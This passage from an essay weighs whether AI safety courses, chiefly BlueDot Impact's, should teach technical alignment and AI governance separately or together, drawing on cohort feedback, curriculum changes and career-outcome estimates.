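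The argument from depth is stronger, because a participant who reads for two or three hours a week can cover only a limited amount. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) says that many people felt lost after introductory courses, because they knew the basics but not enough to find their way through international regulation or the geopolitics of AI. The new course had eight main sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, on subjects such as AI in warfare and how different countries regulate AI, plus optional sessions on law and economics. A general introduction could not fit all this in. But the second session was about technical alignment, so the designers evidently thought that policy specialists still needed some of it.

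### The case for shared teaching

BlueDot Impact has itself given good reasons to learn both subjects. In late 2024, its *Beyond the Intro to Transformative AI course* described alignment and governance as "two complementary tracks" for people who had finished a short introduction. It added that some of the most valuable work combined the two, and that people with both technical and policy expertise were in high demand. The alignment track could lead to technical policy jobs, and the governance track suited technical people who wanted to apply their skills to policy. Someone who wanted a thorough grounding in both would have had to take two courses of about three months each.

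People disagree about how much technical knowledge policy work requires. One commenter in an online discussion thought the alignment problem was not yet relevant to present-day policy, because nobody knew how it should inform policy. But the same discussion included the view that long-term AI strategy is misguided without a deep technical understanding of alignment. Both could be right if the answer depends on the job. An official drafting rules on today's chatbots may need less alignment theory than someone planning for AI that can do most human work.

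A few participants in the summer 2021 round, when all cohorts shared the first four weeks, saw a need for a wider view. One thought that the AGI safety community was "too insular" and needed more conversation between disciplines to keep its conclusions grounded. Another left the course less confident that aligning one AI system with one person would be enough, and more worried about incentives and society-wide problems. Neither was talking about separate tracks, but people who read only technical material might be less likely to come away with the second participant's concerns.

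Newcomers may also choose a track too early. They have to apply for one before they have read much about either, and many will presumably pick the one closest to their degree or current job. In August 2026, Lens Academy, another provider of free AI safety courses, recommended that people who had just finished an introduction take its course on forecasting and strategy "before going deep on a specific track like governance, alignment, or control". Lens Academy was advertising its own course, and it had no objection to specialising later. It also offered a specialised course on verifying limits on computing power.

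Choosing the wrong course need not matter much, since BlueDot's courses are free and people can apply for the other one afterwards. They may not get in, though, because BlueDot was turning down most governance applicants in spring 2026.

Separate tracks can also make it easier for a local group to drop one subject. In late 2022, an organiser of a new AI safety group at the University of Southern California asked a more established group whether a governance track was worth the effort. The new group's members were all stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics, so it would have had to recruit different people for a governance track. A group that runs one combined course can at least give its technical members a week on governance.

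A combined course may spend only one week on governance. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the spring 2026 curriculum of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers both subjects in eight weeks. Participants discuss misaligned goals, threat models, oversight, interpretability and evaluations, and have one session on governance and liability. That session has to cover tort law, computing power, American export controls on China and other regulatory tools, with no work set between meetings. Governance had about the same share of some versions of Ngo's syllabus. One session would give an engineer some idea of governance but would be poor training for a future policy adviser.

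The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) tried a compromise in early 2025. All fellows spent three weeks on the risks of advanced AI and the main strategic questions. Those who continued then spent three weeks in a technical or governance cohort, depending on their background and interests. The format closely resembled the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals. Fellows learned something about the field before specialising, but had only three two-hour sessions to study their specialism.

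Other programmes have kept the tracks separate. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open* offered local groups a technical course or BlueDot's governance curriculum, and reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds completed the programme, with average satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. Those figures combine both tracks, and there are no comparable figures from MIT or Oxford.

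### How much do people mix in practice?

The courses have shared some material, including evaluations and the basics of machine learning, so graduates of one should be able to follow a conversation with graduates of the other.

The cohorts have also been more varied than the course names suggest. BlueDot Impact published comments from several people who took the alignment course in March 2024. A software engineer described a cohort whose members ranged from research engineers to journalists. Another participant had no technical background and was about to start a master's degree in AI ethics, and a machine learning engineer had especially enjoyed the discussions of technical governance. BlueDot chose these comments to promote the next round, so they may not be typical, but they show that a separate alignment course could still bring together people with and without technical backgrounds.

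Some people studied both subjects. One informal group on the chat platform Discord planned to spend eight weeks on AI Safety Fundamentals, then take the governance course and then a more advanced alignment course. BlueDot does not seem to have published how many people took both of its courses.

All graduates can use the same Slack chat workspace, and BlueDot Impact says there are also an alumni directory and networking events. These sometimes bring together people from different cohorts. One participant in 2023, quoted by BlueDot Impact, met a project partner through Slack and planned to work with them again. But both were interested in governance research, so their meeting connected people across cohorts rather than across the two fields.

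Optional events have reached far fewer people than the weekly discussions. In summer 2021, about 30 of the 168 participants came to the average speaker event and about ten to each of the two socials. The free tool that paired participants for one-on-one conversations could handle only 24 people. Those who attended the socials found them very valuable, and the organisers thought that more events and better publicity would help. But in 2024, Jones reported that few people had signed up for the alignment course's coworking events. A shared Slack workspace helps people who look for contacts in another field, but it probably does little for everyone else.

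### The cohorts that BlueDot stopped rearranging

BlueDot's experience with projects is the closest thing to a test of whether people should work with others like themselves. In the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot moved participants into new cohorts for the project phase so that people with similar projects could help one another. The governance course did the same, according to the 2024 page *AI Governance Course*.

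Changing cohorts confused participants on the alignment course, and BlueDot Impact thought they might also have felt less connected to their new cohorts than to the people they had been meeting for weeks. Staff spent a lot of time finding new meeting times and answering questions. From June 2024, people on the alignment course stayed in the same cohort throughout. BlueDot made this change mostly for practical reasons, but it also wanted participants to see a range of projects develop, "rather than being pigeonholed into one specific area".

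Jones reported that 50% of participants in the next round submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, compared with 42% in March. But BlueDot had also introduced templates, regular goal-setting, clearer requirements for peer feedback and examples of good projects, and Jones was unsure which of the changes had caused the improvement.

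Some participants found the feedback less useful because the others in their cohort worked in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise. This problem would probably be greater if one person were training a neural network and another were writing about export controls. All of these participants were on the alignment course, so the round doesn't show how a cohort with equal numbers of technical and policy people would have done. It does suggest that familiarity with a group can matter as much as shared interests. The organisers had suspected something like this in 2021, when they considered moving people to new cohorts halfway through the course. They thought the change might double the number of contacts each person made, but leaned against it because the people in each group would have to get to know each other again.

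### AGI Strategy as a common starting point

In 2025, BlueDot Impact decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024, had done much better on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning than experts expected. BlueDot then interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety. It wrote that it had asked them how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how quickly it might spread to people who would misuse it and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The interviewees' preferred strategies ranged from central government control of AI to decentralised development combined with a more resilient society.

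BlueDot responded with a plan based on "defence in depth", the principle that several independent safeguards are better than one because any of them may fail. The plan had five layers:

1. Prevent people from training unacceptably dangerous AI models.
2. Detect dangerous abilities and behaviour.
3. Constrain what dangerous systems can do.
4. Withstand the harm that gets through.
5. Adapt to a society with AGI.

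These layers cut across the old division between alignment and governance. BlueDot thought governance was necessary for all five, and technical AI safety for at least the second and third. In theory, this was a good argument for teaching the subjects together, since someone designing a safety test and someone writing the law that requires it would be working on the same layer.

BlueDot concluded that it needed more specialists. It planned a two-hour introduction for everyone, then four parallel tracks, then advanced programmes. The two existing courses would become the four tracks: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people building protective systems, and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers.

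Defensive Engineering was not among the courses that BlueDot Impact listed in July 2026, and AGI Strategy had become the recommended first course. BlueDot writes on the course page, *AGI Strategy*, that "most people start here". The course takes 25 hours and is meant for experts from policy, security, operations or engineering, people heading into technical or governance jobs, and serious newcomers. Participants who do not know which direction to take are supposed to leave with a view on what would suit them. In the last unit, participants choose a focus, and BlueDot points them to more specialised courses.

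This addresses much of the worry about choosing too early. It may also help people make contacts across the two fields, because a future researcher and a future civil servant can be in the same cohort of about eight. BlueDot says it groups people by when they are available and does not mention sorting them by background. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, one participant valued that the course treated AGI as a strategic issue as well as a technical one and paid attention to incentives and the capacity of institutions.

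However, the common course does not reach everyone. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* reported in 2026 that BlueDot rejected more than half of applicants and wanted people who were already taking action. The common course also adds 25 hours to a 40-hour course for someone who already knows they want to work in governance.

BlueDot Impact has also changed its advice on the order of the courses. AGI Strategy was a prerequisite for the governance course in spring 2026 and a recommendation in July, and by November BlueDot did not require it. An experienced lawyer can now join a governance cohort without taking AGI Strategy first, though that cohort may include engineers, whom BlueDot also wants on the course.

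### What the career figures can show

The most detailed evidence that any of these courses changed people's careers comes from the alignment track of early 2022. BlueDot Impact estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered places, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff looked through participants' LinkedIn profiles, websites and other public work, sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety more or less full-time. That is 36% of 342, though BlueDot published it as 37%.

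BlueDot estimated that 85 of the 105 additional people had already wanted to work in the field, and that the course had helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot credited the course with their change of direction.

At about £440 for each of the 342 places, the round cost roughly £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of those 20 career changes. This figure is rough, partly because BlueDot wrote in one place that "most of the 20" would not otherwise have been working in AI safety, and in another that all 20 would not. If the true number were 15, the cost would be about £10,000 each. But the calculation leaves out any help the other 85 received. It is also unclear how many of the 342 attended regularly, since BlueDot said it could only guess at attendance in 2022.

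BlueDot had no control group either. ChatGPT came out between the course and the survey, and interest in AI safety grew a lot, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds anyway. The 108 applicants who did not get an offer could have served as a comparison, but only a weak one if BlueDot had turned down the less promising people. Bernardi himself made the general point that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers never find out what participants would have done without it.

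Even a reliable figure for the alignment track would be little help in judging whether separate courses work better. To find out, BlueDot would need to compare them with a mixed course taken by similar people at about the same time, preferably by randomly assigning willing applicants to one or the other. It would also need to measure more than the number of jobs, because separate courses could produce more AI safety researchers but fewer people who can work with policymakers, and a single total would not show the difference. The 123 people might include some who went into governance after the alignment course, but BlueDot did not report how many.

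There seem to be no comparable results for the governance course. BlueDot Impact has published individual stories, including one from an economist who became an AI risk analyst in the British government and called the course the first step in that career. In 2025, BlueDot counted around 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" out of about 5,000 people trained, and in March 2026 it advertised that 25% of graduates found impactful roles within six months. Both figures combine governance with its other courses. None of the post titles up to early June in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) mentions career results for governance graduates. BlueDot reported that the governance course cost about £600 per participant in 2024, but the cost per career change can't be calculated without a count of those changes.
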